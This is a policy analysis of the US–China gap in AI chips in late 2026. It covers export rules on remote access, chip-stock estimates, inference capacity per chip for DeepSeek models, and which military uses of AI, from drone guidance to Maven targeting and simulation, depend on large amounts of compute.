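Few H200s seem to have reached mainland China. The Hindustan Times reports that China has in effect blocked imports of the chip to push its companies towards domestic ones. Many H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the chip shortage became severe enough. Estimates of the compute gap that assume China has no H200s could therefore become outdated quickly, even if American policy doesn't change.

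China's chip shortage could be serious even though Beijing is turning good chips away. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that his company's deficit of computing power could worsen over the next two years, and Tencent has warned that it will train and update its models more slowly. A government can accept a shortage now to build up an industry that it expects to need later, so the refusal shows that Beijing thinks the shortage is worth accepting but is little evidence of how severe it is.

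### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent abroad the chips they couldn't import. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

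"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek-V3's final training run would take about five months on 750 chips of roughly that power. BIS counts data centres together if their owners link them to share work, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

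The rule also covers chips already abroad, so the owner of a foreign data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even for chips bought years ago. Renting through a middleman also counts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely smuggling routes. They don't need one if the buyer is headquartered in the United States and they report the sale. There is an exception for ordinary recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

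How much supply China will lose depends on how many licences BIS grants. In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS said that some operators already serving Chinese customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that it would consider each request individually. The law firm Dechert reports in *New AI Export Controls* (2026) that, according to BIS, earlier rules already restricted some remote-access arrangements, and that BIS will review existing deployments as a priority. China would lose up to a quarter of its compute if BIS refused every request and nobody evaded the rule, but the loss could be small if BIS approved most requests. Nobody outside the agency yet knows which is more likely.

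The threshold will probably restrict training more than inference. A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so a developer can't spread it over many unconnected sites. But separate copies of a finished model can run at separate sites. Under the terms the law firms describe, a Chinese company might rent a few hundred chips at each of several unlinked data centres and stay under the limit at each. BIS could object to this, and it has asked for public comments on the rule until January.

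Evasion is also possible. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, expects that middlemen may be able to lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. This would work only if data centres failed to find out who their real customers were. Smuggling may become harder too, because Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, but this would not affect the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips already in China.

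### How wide the gap is in late 2026

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the gap at the end of 2025. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were about 3 percent of the world total, which was therefore about 22 million. The five American companies owned 71 percent of that total, or about 15.5 million. China had made or legally imported about 1.2 million, so the American companies had about 13 times as much. Adding the smuggled chips raises China's stock to about 1.9 million and lowers the ratio to eight to one. That stock was only slightly larger than the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* attributes to OpenAI alone. If a quarter of the compute China uses comes from rented chips, its total rises to about 2.5 million and the ratio falls to six to one.

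The gap has probably widened since. Nvidia's expected production for 2026, 23 million H100-equivalents, is more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. If the United States gets 72 percent of it, the same share of compute it has received since 2022, the American total will reach about 32 million. Huawei's production would bring the stock inside China to about 2.7 million, for a ratio of nearly 12 to one. The ratio would be ten to one if smugglers also bring in about 480,000, as they did in 2025, and between seven and eight to one if China keeps its rented chips. These estimates leave out Google's own chips on the American side and those of smaller makers on the Chinese side.

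Memory complicates these ratios for inference. For work that depends on memory speed, counting each H20 as 1.2 H100s instead of 0.15 would raise the stock inside China at the end of 2025 to about 3.4 million and cut the American lead from 8:1 to between 4:1 and 5:1. The increase comes from chips China bought before April 2025. In new supply, China is further behind in memory than in processing power. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable HBM at 73 times Huawei's for 2026. The newest chips also improve inference more than their processing power suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year while processing power grew 2.6 times, and most of the new chips went to the United States.

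The US lead over China in total processing power in late 2026 will plausibly be between six to one and twelve to one. That range matches Rhodium Group's estimate for 2027 and includes Heim's round figure of ten. For inference that depends mainly on memory, four to one is a reasonable low case. The overall gap would be closer to six to one if China admitted the H200s or kept most of its access to chips abroad, and closer to twelve to one if BIS refused the licences and enforcement against smuggling improved.

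## How many AI systems a given stock of chips can run

An American lead of six or twelve to one in compute doesn't automatically mean six or twelve times as many AI systems at work. The number of systems a country can run at once depends on four things:

*systems running at once = chips available × share given to the task × fraction of time the chips are usefully busy ÷ chips that one system needs*

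A system here means one instance of a model doing one job, such as answering an analyst or acting as an agent. Suppose a government has 10,000 chips, assigns half of them to a task and keeps those doing useful work 60 percent of the time. That is equivalent to 3,000 chips working constantly. If each system needs a fiftieth of a chip, the government can run 150,000 systems at once.

A country with fewer chips than its rival can run as many AI systems on a task if it gives that task a large enough share of its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers and half for research and development. A government would also have to divide its chips among many uses. If the United States had ten times as many chips as China but gave 2 percent of them to a military task, China could run as many systems on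 that task by giving it 20 percent of its own.

Chips also lose time to breakdowns and uneven demand. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) estimated how much text DeepSeek could process with the roughly 16,000 Huawei chips it reportedly has. Running DeepSeek's largest model, V4 Pro, the chips could in theory handle 6.9 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word) a day, but he thought 3.1 to 4.8 trillion, or 45 to 70 percent of that, was more realistic. A military headquarters would probably have more uneven demand than a public chatbot, with its chips underused in quiet weeks and overloaded in a crisis.

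The number of chips that one system needs varies far more than this, from a sixtieth of a chip to most of a chip in the published tests described below.

### Memory and batching

A model can run only if its weights fit in the chips' memory. DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning version, R1, each have 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 671 gigabytes. An Nvidia H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so serving even one user takes at least nine chips. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek released it with both 8-bit and 4-bit weights, according to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026). The 8-bit version would fill 20 H800s, or 13 Huawei chips with 128 gigabytes each. In practice operators use more chips, because they also need memory for other things. The sample settings in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running the model with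 a popular open-source program, spread it over 32 Huawei devices. The smaller V4 Flash fits on a single eight-chip Huawei server, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*.

A chip can use one set of weights to serve many users at once, a technique known as batching. Because the chip has to read the weights again for each token it generates, a processor serving only one user spends most of its time waiting for memory. According to ChinaTalk, chips typically use about 10 percent of their processing power when generating text, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training. If the chip reads the weights once and applies them to 100 conversations, it generates 100 tokens instead of one.

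Suppose, with invented numbers, that at each step reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.3 milliseconds per user. A single user gets a token every 20.3 milliseconds, or about 49 a second. With 100 users, each step takes 50 milliseconds, so each user gets 20 tokens a second and the chip produces 2,000 a second in total. Serving 100 users at once therefore cuts each user's speed to about 40 percent of what a single user would get, but raises the chip's total output about 40 times.

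Memory is one of several limits on the size of a batch. For every conversation, the chip stores a record of the text so far, which it consults before writing each new token. The record grows with the length of the text, leaving less memory for other users. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that each Huawei chip running R1 could serve 128 users at once with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, but 96 with prompts of about 4,000 tokens.

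Generating each user's text faster reduces a chip's capacity more than handling longer text does. When Zuo and colleagues required the chip to write each user's text about three times as fast, it could serve only eight users instead of 96, and its total output fell from 1,943 tokens a second to 538.

The mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek uses makes batching less efficient for small groups. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, but different users' questions use different parts of the model. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), an analysis by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that a large batch may therefore force the chips to read nearly all the parameters. An operator then needs many more simultaneous users to run the chips efficiently. A unit doing secret work that ran V4 Pro on its own closed network for 20 analysts would need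 about as many chips to hold the weights as one serving hundreds, and would leave most of their capacity unused.

Because memory limits inference, controls on memory chips may restrict running models more than training them. Heim made this point to ChinaTalk about US controls on high-bandwidth memory, though he did not think the official documents gave it as a reason.

### From chips to agents

According to DeepSeek's *open infra index*, each of its eight-H800 servers read 73,700 tokens a second or wrote 14,800, which is 1,850 written tokens a second per chip. The company also reported that over 24 hours in February 2025 its service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using about 227 servers on average.

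By those totals, each chip supported about 51 conversations at once. An output of 168 billion tokens a day is 1.94 million a second. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so about 93,000 conversations were in progress at any moment, spread over the roughly 1,800 chips in the 227 servers. This average includes the chips that processed prompts, which by DeepSeek's figures made up about two fifths of the total.

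Huawei's chips did about as well on the same model. Zuo and colleagues, who work for Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow, used 96 chips to read prompts and 160 to write answers. With 96 users on each writing chip, the system could hold 15,360 conversations, or 60 for each of the 256 chips. That was a controlled test, whereas DeepSeek's result came from serving the public. In a comparable test by DeepSeek, an H800 wrote 2,325 tokens a second against the Huawei chip's 1,943, which made the Huawei chip a little over four fifths as fast. Huawei's engineers later reached 2,400, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). None of these tests was independent.

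Nvidia's H20 did worse than its reputation as an inference chip suggests. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Ant Group ran R1 on H20s and got 5,700 output tokens a second from each server, or about 710 per chip. An H20 has only 15 percent of the H800's processing power but produced 38 percent as many tokens as each of DeepSeek's H800s, so memory mattered more than processing power. Even so, 710 tokens is only a third of what an H100 produced in a similar test, although the H20's peak inference speed is 20 percent higher. If each of China's H20s counts as a third of an H100, the American lead in inference at the end of 2025 was about seven to one, rather than the four or five to one that peak speed implies.

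Agents put a much heavier load on chips than conversations do. At each step, an agent that repairs software rereads its instructions, the files it has opened and everything it has done so far, then often writes only a short command. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* (2026) recorded sessions in which the median request contained 88,000 tokens and the median response 413. Systems can avoid much of this work by storing text they have already processed, but this takes up memory.

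Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test for this kind of work. The firm replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a set of chips and adds agents until more than a quarter of the requests fall below a target speed, or answers take too long to start. Nvidia reports that, running V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second, its GB300 chip supported 57.5 agents and the older H200 supported 1.4.

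The GB300's fortyfold advantage over the H200, which is one generation older, comes partly from how the chips are connected. GB300s work in racks of 72 closely linked chips, so each chip can hold a small part of the model and use it for a very large number of agents. The comparison also favored the GB300s because Nvidia tuned them itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and warned that they could probably do better. The H200 is still a capable inference chip. vLLM reports that it generated 2,200 tokens a second on an earlier, smaller DeepSeek model. But the fortyfold gap casts doubt on ChinaTalk's suggestion in 2025 that a chip one generation old might keep 60 to 70 percent of the newest chip's inference performance. For the largest models working as agents, China's stock of older Nvidia chips may be less useful than its processing power suggests.

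No one has published a comparable test of Huawei's newest chips, but Cunningham's estimates allow a rough figure. He calculates that a GB300 does about three times as much inference as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that one Nvidia chip was worth about four of Huawei's, and Cunningham considers that ratio reasonable for planning. At four to one, a Huawei chip would support about 14 agents. The table applies these figures to the government in the earlier example, which has 10,000 chips but only 3,000 that are busy and working on the task.

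| Chip and model | Work | Systems per busy chip | Systems on 3,000 busy chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek V3 and R1 (public service, 2025) | Conversations, about 20 tokens a second | 51 | about 150,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, DeepSeek R1 (Huawei test, 2025) | Conversations, about 20 tokens a second | 60 | about 180,000 |
| Nvidia GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro (tuned by Nvidia, 2026) | Coding agents, 30 tokens a second | 57.5 | about 170,000 |
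| Huawei Ascend 950DT, DeepSeek V4 Pro (estimate, 2026) | Coding agents, 30 tokens a second | about 14 | about 43,000 |
| Nvidia H200, DeepSeek V4 Pro (not tuned by Nvidia, 2026) | Coding agents, 30 tokens a second | 1.4 | about 4,000 |

The 43,000 agents on Huawei chips could work around the clock, which would give them the same weekly hours as about 180,000 people working 40 hours each. But an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

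The fourfold difference between the Nvidia and Huawei chips is per chip. Estimates in H100-equivalents already account for speed, so multiplying them by four would count the same advantage twice. Cunningham puts the gap at about five to one in raw processing power and about three to one in inference. A count based on processing power may therefore understate what Huawei's best chips can do, although a shortage of fast memory limits how many of them Huawei can make.

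Software can change all these figures quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that software improvements alone raised the output of Nvidia's B200 running DeepSeek's V4 Pro about 1.7 times in the six weeks after the model's release. DeepSeek has also reduced the memory its models need. V4's design shrinks the stored record of a conversation about fiftyfold for texts of a million tokens.

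Some analysts have argued that such efficiency could make up for China's shortage of chips. ChinaTalk's 2025 essay on the H20 put the cost of running R1 at about a twenty-seventh of that of OpenAI's o1, and estimated that if China were 30 times as efficient, it could run nearly twice as much inference as the United States with a fifteenth of the hardware. But this assumes that Americans would keep using the less efficient model. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its methods, so American companies could run R1 themselves or copy what made it cheap. If both countries have equally good models and software, the amount of inference each can run depends only on its hardware.

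### Using more compute for better or faster answers

The calculation so far assumes that both countries use the same amount of compute on each job. But a country with more chips could also use more compute on each job and get better results from the same model weights.

One use of the extra chip time is longer reasoning before each answer, which ChinaTalk's essay on the H20 describes as a way to make a model more capable after training.

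Another way is to have the model attempt the same task several times and keep the best result. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem and a reliable test can identify a correct answer. Ten independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again. Extra attempts also help much less without a reliable test. A programmer can run software to see whether it works, but an analyst with ten different assessments of an enemy's intentions has no such test. Another copy of the model could compare the assessments, but it would tend to make the same mistakes.

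Extra compute can also make a model faster. At the slower setting that Zuo and colleagues tested, a model would need 82 minutes to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. At the fastest setting it would need 25 minutes but use 3.6 times as much chip time. A commander who has to decide within an hour might think the extra chip time worthwhile.

An organisation with ten times as many chips can therefore run ten times as many systems, give each one ten times the compute, or do some of both. If it gives each system more compute, its systems may perform better than a rival's even though a comparison of the two models would show no difference. The best measurements of this advantage come from cyber tests.

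### What a tenfold lead is worth

Heim assumed that output grows in proportion to compute. A more general assumption is that output grows as compute raised to some power, the returns exponent. If one country has *g* times as much compute for a task as another, and the exponent is *b*, its output is *g* to the power *b* times as large. An exponent of 1 is Heim's assumption. At 0.5, a country needs four times the compute to double its output, and at 0.25 it needs sixteen times.

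| Lead in compute | Lead in output, exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 to 1 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 to 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 to 1 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

These figures are only an illustration. Nobody has measured such an exponent for military work in general, and it would differ from task to task. But the table shows that the exponent can matter more than the size of the compute gap. With an exponent of 0.25, doubling the compute lead from six times to twelve times raises the output advantage only from 1.6 times to 1.9 times. With a tenfold compute lead, increasing the exponent from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the output advantage from 1.8 times to 3.2 times.

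With repeated attempts, the exponent depends on how likely a single attempt is to succeed. Suppose again that the attempts are independent and that a reliable test identifies success. If a single attempt has a 1 percent chance, ten attempts raise it to 9.6 percent, almost ten times as much, for an exponent of 0.98. If a single attempt has a 20 percent chance, ten attempts multiply the chance by about 4.5, for an exponent of 0.65. At 60 percent, ten attempts make success almost certain but multiply the chance by only 1.7, for an exponent of 0.22. Extra compute therefore helps most on problems that the model can barely solve. If models improve, the same problems become easier and extra attempts at them add less.

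Work that divides into separate pieces, such as reading intercepted messages, should have an exponent close to 1 until the pieces run out. The exponent may be somewhat lower if an agency reads the most promising messages first, because the later ones will be less useful.

An advantage in output also doesn't translate directly into a military advantage. A tenfold lead may provide no military benefit if the side with less compute can already do everything the task requires. If both sides are racing to find and exploit the same weakness, a 1.8-fold lead might decide the outcome.

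### Chinese companies that could not meet demand

Chinese AI companies have already had good models without enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to use them. After Zhipu released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, demand for its coding service overwhelmed its servers. The company limited new sign-ups to 20 percent of the earlier daily number, according to an opinion article published by the Asia Society that argues for tighter chip controls. According to the same article, DeepSeek's service repeatedly slows down or fails, a sign that the company has too few chips for inference.

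Zhipu's cap is what the formula predicts when a model is good but chips are scarce. Anyone could download GLM-4.7, but that did not increase the number of customers Zhipu could serve. The cap is weaker evidence about how short of chips China was as a whole, because a company can run out of capacity when demand jumps even in a country with plenty of chips, since installing new servers takes time. Unreliable service can also have other causes, such as software faults.

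Other evidence points to a milder shortage, at least at some companies and times. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told ChinaTalk at the end of 2024 that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, which he found surprising if China was short of them. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly handle its paid traffic in 2026, which he puts at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. But that depends on which model customers use. His theoretical figure for the same chips is 24 trillion tokens a day with the smaller V4 Flash, about three and a half times as many as with V4 Pro, and he estimates that Flash already handles 70 percent of DeepSeek's agent traffic. Some customers may prefer a cheaper model, but a company short of chips could also move customers to a smaller model to keep its service running, in which case the shortage would lead to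 weaker answers rather than a cap on sign-ups.

Whether the Chinese military would face the same shortage depends on how much compute it needs and whether it gets priority over other customers. If a PLA unit had needed a few percent of Zhipu's capacity in the weeks after GLM-4.7's release, the company could have provided it by turning away a few more programmers. If the PLA had needed most of that capacity, Zhipu would have had to cut off many existing customers, or Beijing would have had to find chips elsewhere.

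## Which military uses need large amounts of compute

Extra compute greatly improves some military uses of AI and does almost nothing for others. Giving the same model more chip time helps until something else limits the task, such as the amount of data to process. A missile's seeker examines one scene for a few seconds, after which more compute has nothing to process. A system that reads intercepted messages can use more compute whenever an antenna collects more of them.

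Where the computation happens also matters, because the American lead of six or twelve to one is in data-centre chips, and a weapon with its own processor doesn't use those in flight.

### Guidance and target recognition on weapons

A drone that finds its own target runs a small computer-vision model, a neural network that marks the objects it recognises in each camera frame, such as a tank or a radar truck. The guidance software then steers the drone towards the chosen target. Engineers train the model beforehand in a data centre, so in flight the drone needs only the finished model and a processor fast enough to keep up with the camera.

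Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone's camera takes 30 frames a second and the processor needs 10 milliseconds for each, so it is busy less than a third of the time. At 50 metres a second, the drone flies half a metre while the processor works on one frame. A processor ten times as fast would cut that to five centimetres, which makes little difference against a vehicle several metres long. The designer could use the spare capacity for a larger model or sharper images, which would help with distant or camouflaged targets, but only as far as the camera captured enough detail.

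Edge computing means running a model on the weapon, vehicle or ship itself. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that forces need it on ships, in aircraft and at forward bases, where an enemy may jam the link to a data centre. Edge processors have to run on limited power, so they differ from data-centre chips. Dotterrer also says that abilities first seen only in the best models can run on consumer-grade hardware within about a year. If that holds for weapons, a drone with a modest processor would be about a year behind the best models.

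Most weapons in service use much older chips. Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation with a length in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more circuits in the same area. The South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately* cites Zhou Chenming of Yuan Wang, a military think tank in Beijing, after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. He said that the PLA's active weapons mostly use 45- and 28-nanometre chips and do not need Nvidia's A100 or H100. The 2022 American rules applied to processors at 16 nanometres and below, and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, could already mass-produce 28-nanometre chips.

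American weapons are similar. In 2022 the South China Morning Post compared the main processor of the F-35, the newest American stealth fighter, to an Intel consumer chip from around 2004. Weapons take many years to develop, and their designers value stability and resistance to interference more than speed.

Zhou's claim is about weapons already in service, whose designers chose the chips long ago, so it is weaker evidence about the autonomous weapons both countries are now developing. Federico Mantellassi of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told the same newspaper that more advanced chips would make such weapons more accurate and capable. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wants tighter export controls, which makes him a more credible source for the mature-chip argument. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), he concedes that several military uses of AI,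 particularly computer vision, do not necessarily need advanced chips. He concludes that stricter controls would not threaten China's military AI ambitions "across the board".

Even weapons that need better chips need only about one each. An army with 100,000 attack drones needs about 100,000 processors, because a second one in each drone would add little. The amount of compute a country can use in its weapons therefore depends on how many it builds. Most of the Pentagon's 2026 budget line for AI and autonomy also went to unmanned systems themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, $11.1 billion of the $13.4 billion went to unmanned aircraft and maritime systems, and $1.2 billion went to supporting software.

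### Processing intelligence and sensor data

Armed forces collect far more images, radar tracks and intercepted messages than their analysts can examine. AI models can search images for vehicles, translate and summarise text, and combine reports from different sensors about the same object (sensor fusion). Most of this work runs in secure data centres.

The best public evidence of how much compute military AI needs comes from the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. Maven began in 2017 as a project to label drone footage. The software company Palantir has since developed it into a system that analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Maven also runs language models, including a government version of xAI's Grok.

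A Pentagon official said in September that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware reported just over 20,000 active users in March, so the two counts probably define a user differently.

Only one publicly available number shows how heavily Maven's language models are used. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a court statement in June that Maven's users processed nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, or up to six million pages of text (C4ISRNET, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, 2026).

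That is a small load for a modern data centre. DeepSeek's public service, at the load described in the previous section, handled roughly 430 million tokens a day per chip. At that rate, two billion tokens would keep about five chips busy. Writing tokens takes longer than reading them, so Maven's models would need about 13 chips if they wrote all the tokens instead of mostly reading them. A model the size of DeepSeek's needs at least nine H800s just to hold its weights, which is more than one ordinary eight-chip server has, but two could do the work.

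The true requirement is larger. Use probably peaks during the working day and in a crisis, and Grok may be a larger model than DeepSeek's. Stanley's figure also leaves out other networks. Until October 2026, Marines could reach Maven only through a separate network for secret material, and about 5,500 of them used Maven in one month that summer (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). But even if these factors multiplied the requirement by 50, the total would be a few hundred chips.

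Demand could grow much faster if Maven's users relied on agents instead of asking questions themselves. In the coding sessions SemiAnalysis recorded, the median request contained 88,000 tokens. Two billion tokens would cover about 23,000 such requests, which eight agents could make in a day if each sent one every 30 seconds. If each of Maven's 100,000 users had an agent working constantly, then at the rates in the previous section, the system would need about 1,700 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or about 7,000 of Huawei's newest ones. DeepSeek alone reportedly has 16,000 Huawei chips.

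No public figure exists for the compute that Maven uses to analyse images and video, but a hypothetical example suggests how widely it could vary. Suppose 1,000 drones each send back 30 frames a second. If a data-centre chip running a small vision model can process 300 frames a second, the job takes 100 chips. If analysts instead used a general-purpose model that turned each frame into 1,000 tokens, the chips would have to process 30 million tokens a second, which would take about 3,300 chips at the speed of DeepSeek's servers. Sending that model only one frame a second from each drone would cut the number to about 110. Maven's detectors are vision models trained on millions of labelled images, so its load is probably closer to the first case.

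Bresnick argues that fusing sensor feeds, running language models and supporting decisions all require advanced compute, and that a lack of the best hardware may keep the PLA from using AI as broadly as it wants. Zhou also granted that armed forces need supercomputers and large language models, though he thought China had developed its own substitute chips. Bresnick gives no quantities, and his argument better supports a need for advanced chips than a need for many of them. A headquarters may well need a few dozen advanced chips with fast memory, but export controls can hardly keep so few from the PLA when smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands into China.

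American officials do complain of a shortage. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called compute "one of our biggest challenges" at the September conference that Harper covered. He said the Pentagon needs secure compute because it can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. He said it also wants chips in the regions where it expects to fight, some of them in containers close to the front. Mazol was asking Congress to pay for government-owned data centres, so he had a reason to stress the problem. Still, his complaint suggests that an American surplus of commercial chips doesn't automatically reach the people who handle secret data.

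Stanley went further in his court statement, saying that fielding data centres at massive scale was as fundamental to defence as making munitions, according to Anews' *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (2026). The government was seeking to dismiss a lawsuit that could shut down the gas turbines powering xAI's data centres. Stanley mainly argued that xAI needs those data centres to train better versions of Grok. Judging by his own token figure, running the current version for Maven's users on the top-secret network takes very little of their capacity.

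While an intelligence agency has a backlog of data, the benefit of more compute grows almost in proportion to the amount added. Once the agency has processed everything its sensors collect, extra chips only let it examine the same material more thoroughly or faster. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports Stanley saying that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets marked. Cutting those minutes to seconds would help only if someone could act that quickly.

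### Decision support and the control of drone swarms

A decision-support system gathers and analyses information, then proposes actions to commanders. One of Maven's tools suggests which aircraft and munitions to use against each target. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that oversaw Maven, said in March that the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to a second-hand report in Tom's Hardware.

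In the war with Iran, which the United States began on 28 February 2026 as Operation Epic Fury, the pace of strikes was far below the rate Whitworth described. Stanley told the conference that American forces had hit 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help, or about 14 an hour. At Whitworth's rate, Maven could have produced 13,000 recommendations in 13 hours. This comparison overstates Maven's spare capacity, because officers reject some recommendations and several may concern the same target. But even if officers had rejected nine out of ten, Maven would still have had plenty of capacity left.

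Aircraft and munitions probably limited the pace of US strikes. By 18 March, US forces had struck more than 7,800 targets and flown more than 8,000 combat flights, according to US Central Command figures in Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026). That is about one target per flight, though some flights may not have carried out strikes, and ships and ground launchers may have hit some of the targets. If the 38 days began with the war, the rate fell after 18 March from about 430 targets a day to about 260. Possible reasons include fewer remaining targets, dwindling munitions and a decision to hold back. A shortage of compute is an unlikely reason, since the Pentagon was adding Maven users that year.

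Much of the analysis was also done before the fighting. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said months and in some cases years of planning had gone into the target set, according to The Sentinel's *US Strikes 1,000+ Iran Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. A country with fewer chips could prepare a similar list of fixed targets by starting earlier. It could not do so for mobile missile launchers or ships, which have to be found and struck before they move, so extra compute is more valuable against them.

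Human review also limits how fast targeting can go. Palantir says that humans select and approve targets. If an officer needed ten minutes to review each recommendation, reviewing 1,000 an hour would take 167 officers. With Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the 2003 Iraq war. That saving came from having the software, and running it on ten times as many chips wouldn't reduce the 20 people to two.

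More output also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Extra compute might improve a plan, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect, and commanders, like intelligence analysts, have no quick way to test which answer is best.

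The war exposed planning problems that AI might help with. Stanley said it showed that the military needs to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, and that the Pentagon is not good at connecting its supply and logistics data. A language model can work with stock records only after someone has connected them, and more chips don't speed up that work much.

Controlling a swarm of drones means repeatedly deciding where each drone should go and what it should attack. The simplest version of this problem, assigning drones to targets, takes little compute. The number of steps in a standard method grows with the cube of the number of drones, so assigning 1,000 drones to 1,000 targets takes about a billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in a few seconds at most. Planning is much harder when defenders react and some drones lose contact, and it could then take far more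 compute.

However, the drones would probably have to do much of that planning themselves, because an enemy can jam their links to a data centre. Their own processors, their radios and the number of drones would limit what the swarm can do. Bresnick reports that the PLA has asked suppliers for swarms that can coordinate attacks, but he gives no figures for the compute they need. A lead in data-centre compute could still help engineers train a swarm's control software beforehand, over millions of simulated flights.

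### Simulation, wargaming and weapons design

Simulations can use almost any amount of compute because there is nearly always a more detailed version to try. They run in data centres, usually long before a war.

To simulate the air around a hypersonic missile, engineers divide the space into small cells and calculate how the pressure, temperature and speed in each change over many short time steps. Halving the width of the cells gives eight times as many and usually requires time steps half as long, so the calculation takes 16 times the compute. Ten times the compute allows cells about 1.8 times finer. If fineness is the output that matters, the returns exponent is 0.25.

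Wargames give somewhat better returns on compute. Suppose planners simulate a naval battle 100 times, with chance deciding which missiles hit, and their side wins about half the time. Their estimate of the chance of winning has a typical error of about five percentage points. With 1,000 runs the error falls to 1.6 points, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of runs (an exponent of 0.5). But the planners may have assumed the wrong accuracy for the enemy's missiles, and more runs would not correct that. Once the error from wrong assumptions is larger than the error from chance, more compute adds little.

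Designers can also search for better weapons by simulating many candidate designs. If the designs' quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Using ten times the compute to test ten times as many designs therefore improves the best one by only about 0.7 standard deviations. That could still matter if a slightly longer range put a missile beyond the reach of enemy defences.

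When the US introduced the controls in October 2022, BIS said that China could use advanced computing to produce weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, and a Commerce Department official pointed to China's investment in supercomputers. Neither quantified the military benefit. Defense One reports that the Pentagon is adding modelling and simulation to Maven, but there are no public figures for how much compute this will take or how much the PLA uses.

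The American lead in AI chips may also be a poor measure of its advantage in this kind of work. Physics simulations often use 64-bit numbers for precision, while AI chips get much of their speed from shorter ones, and Epoch AI's H100-equivalents count 8-bit calculations. China can run many of these simulations on ordinary supercomputers. The gap in AI chips matters more for neural networks that learn to approximate the physics, and for AI agents that might one day do engineering work. If such agents could carry out whole projects, the number of designs a country could develop might grow almost in proportion to its compute, as Heim expects for research in general, but nobody has tested this on weapons.

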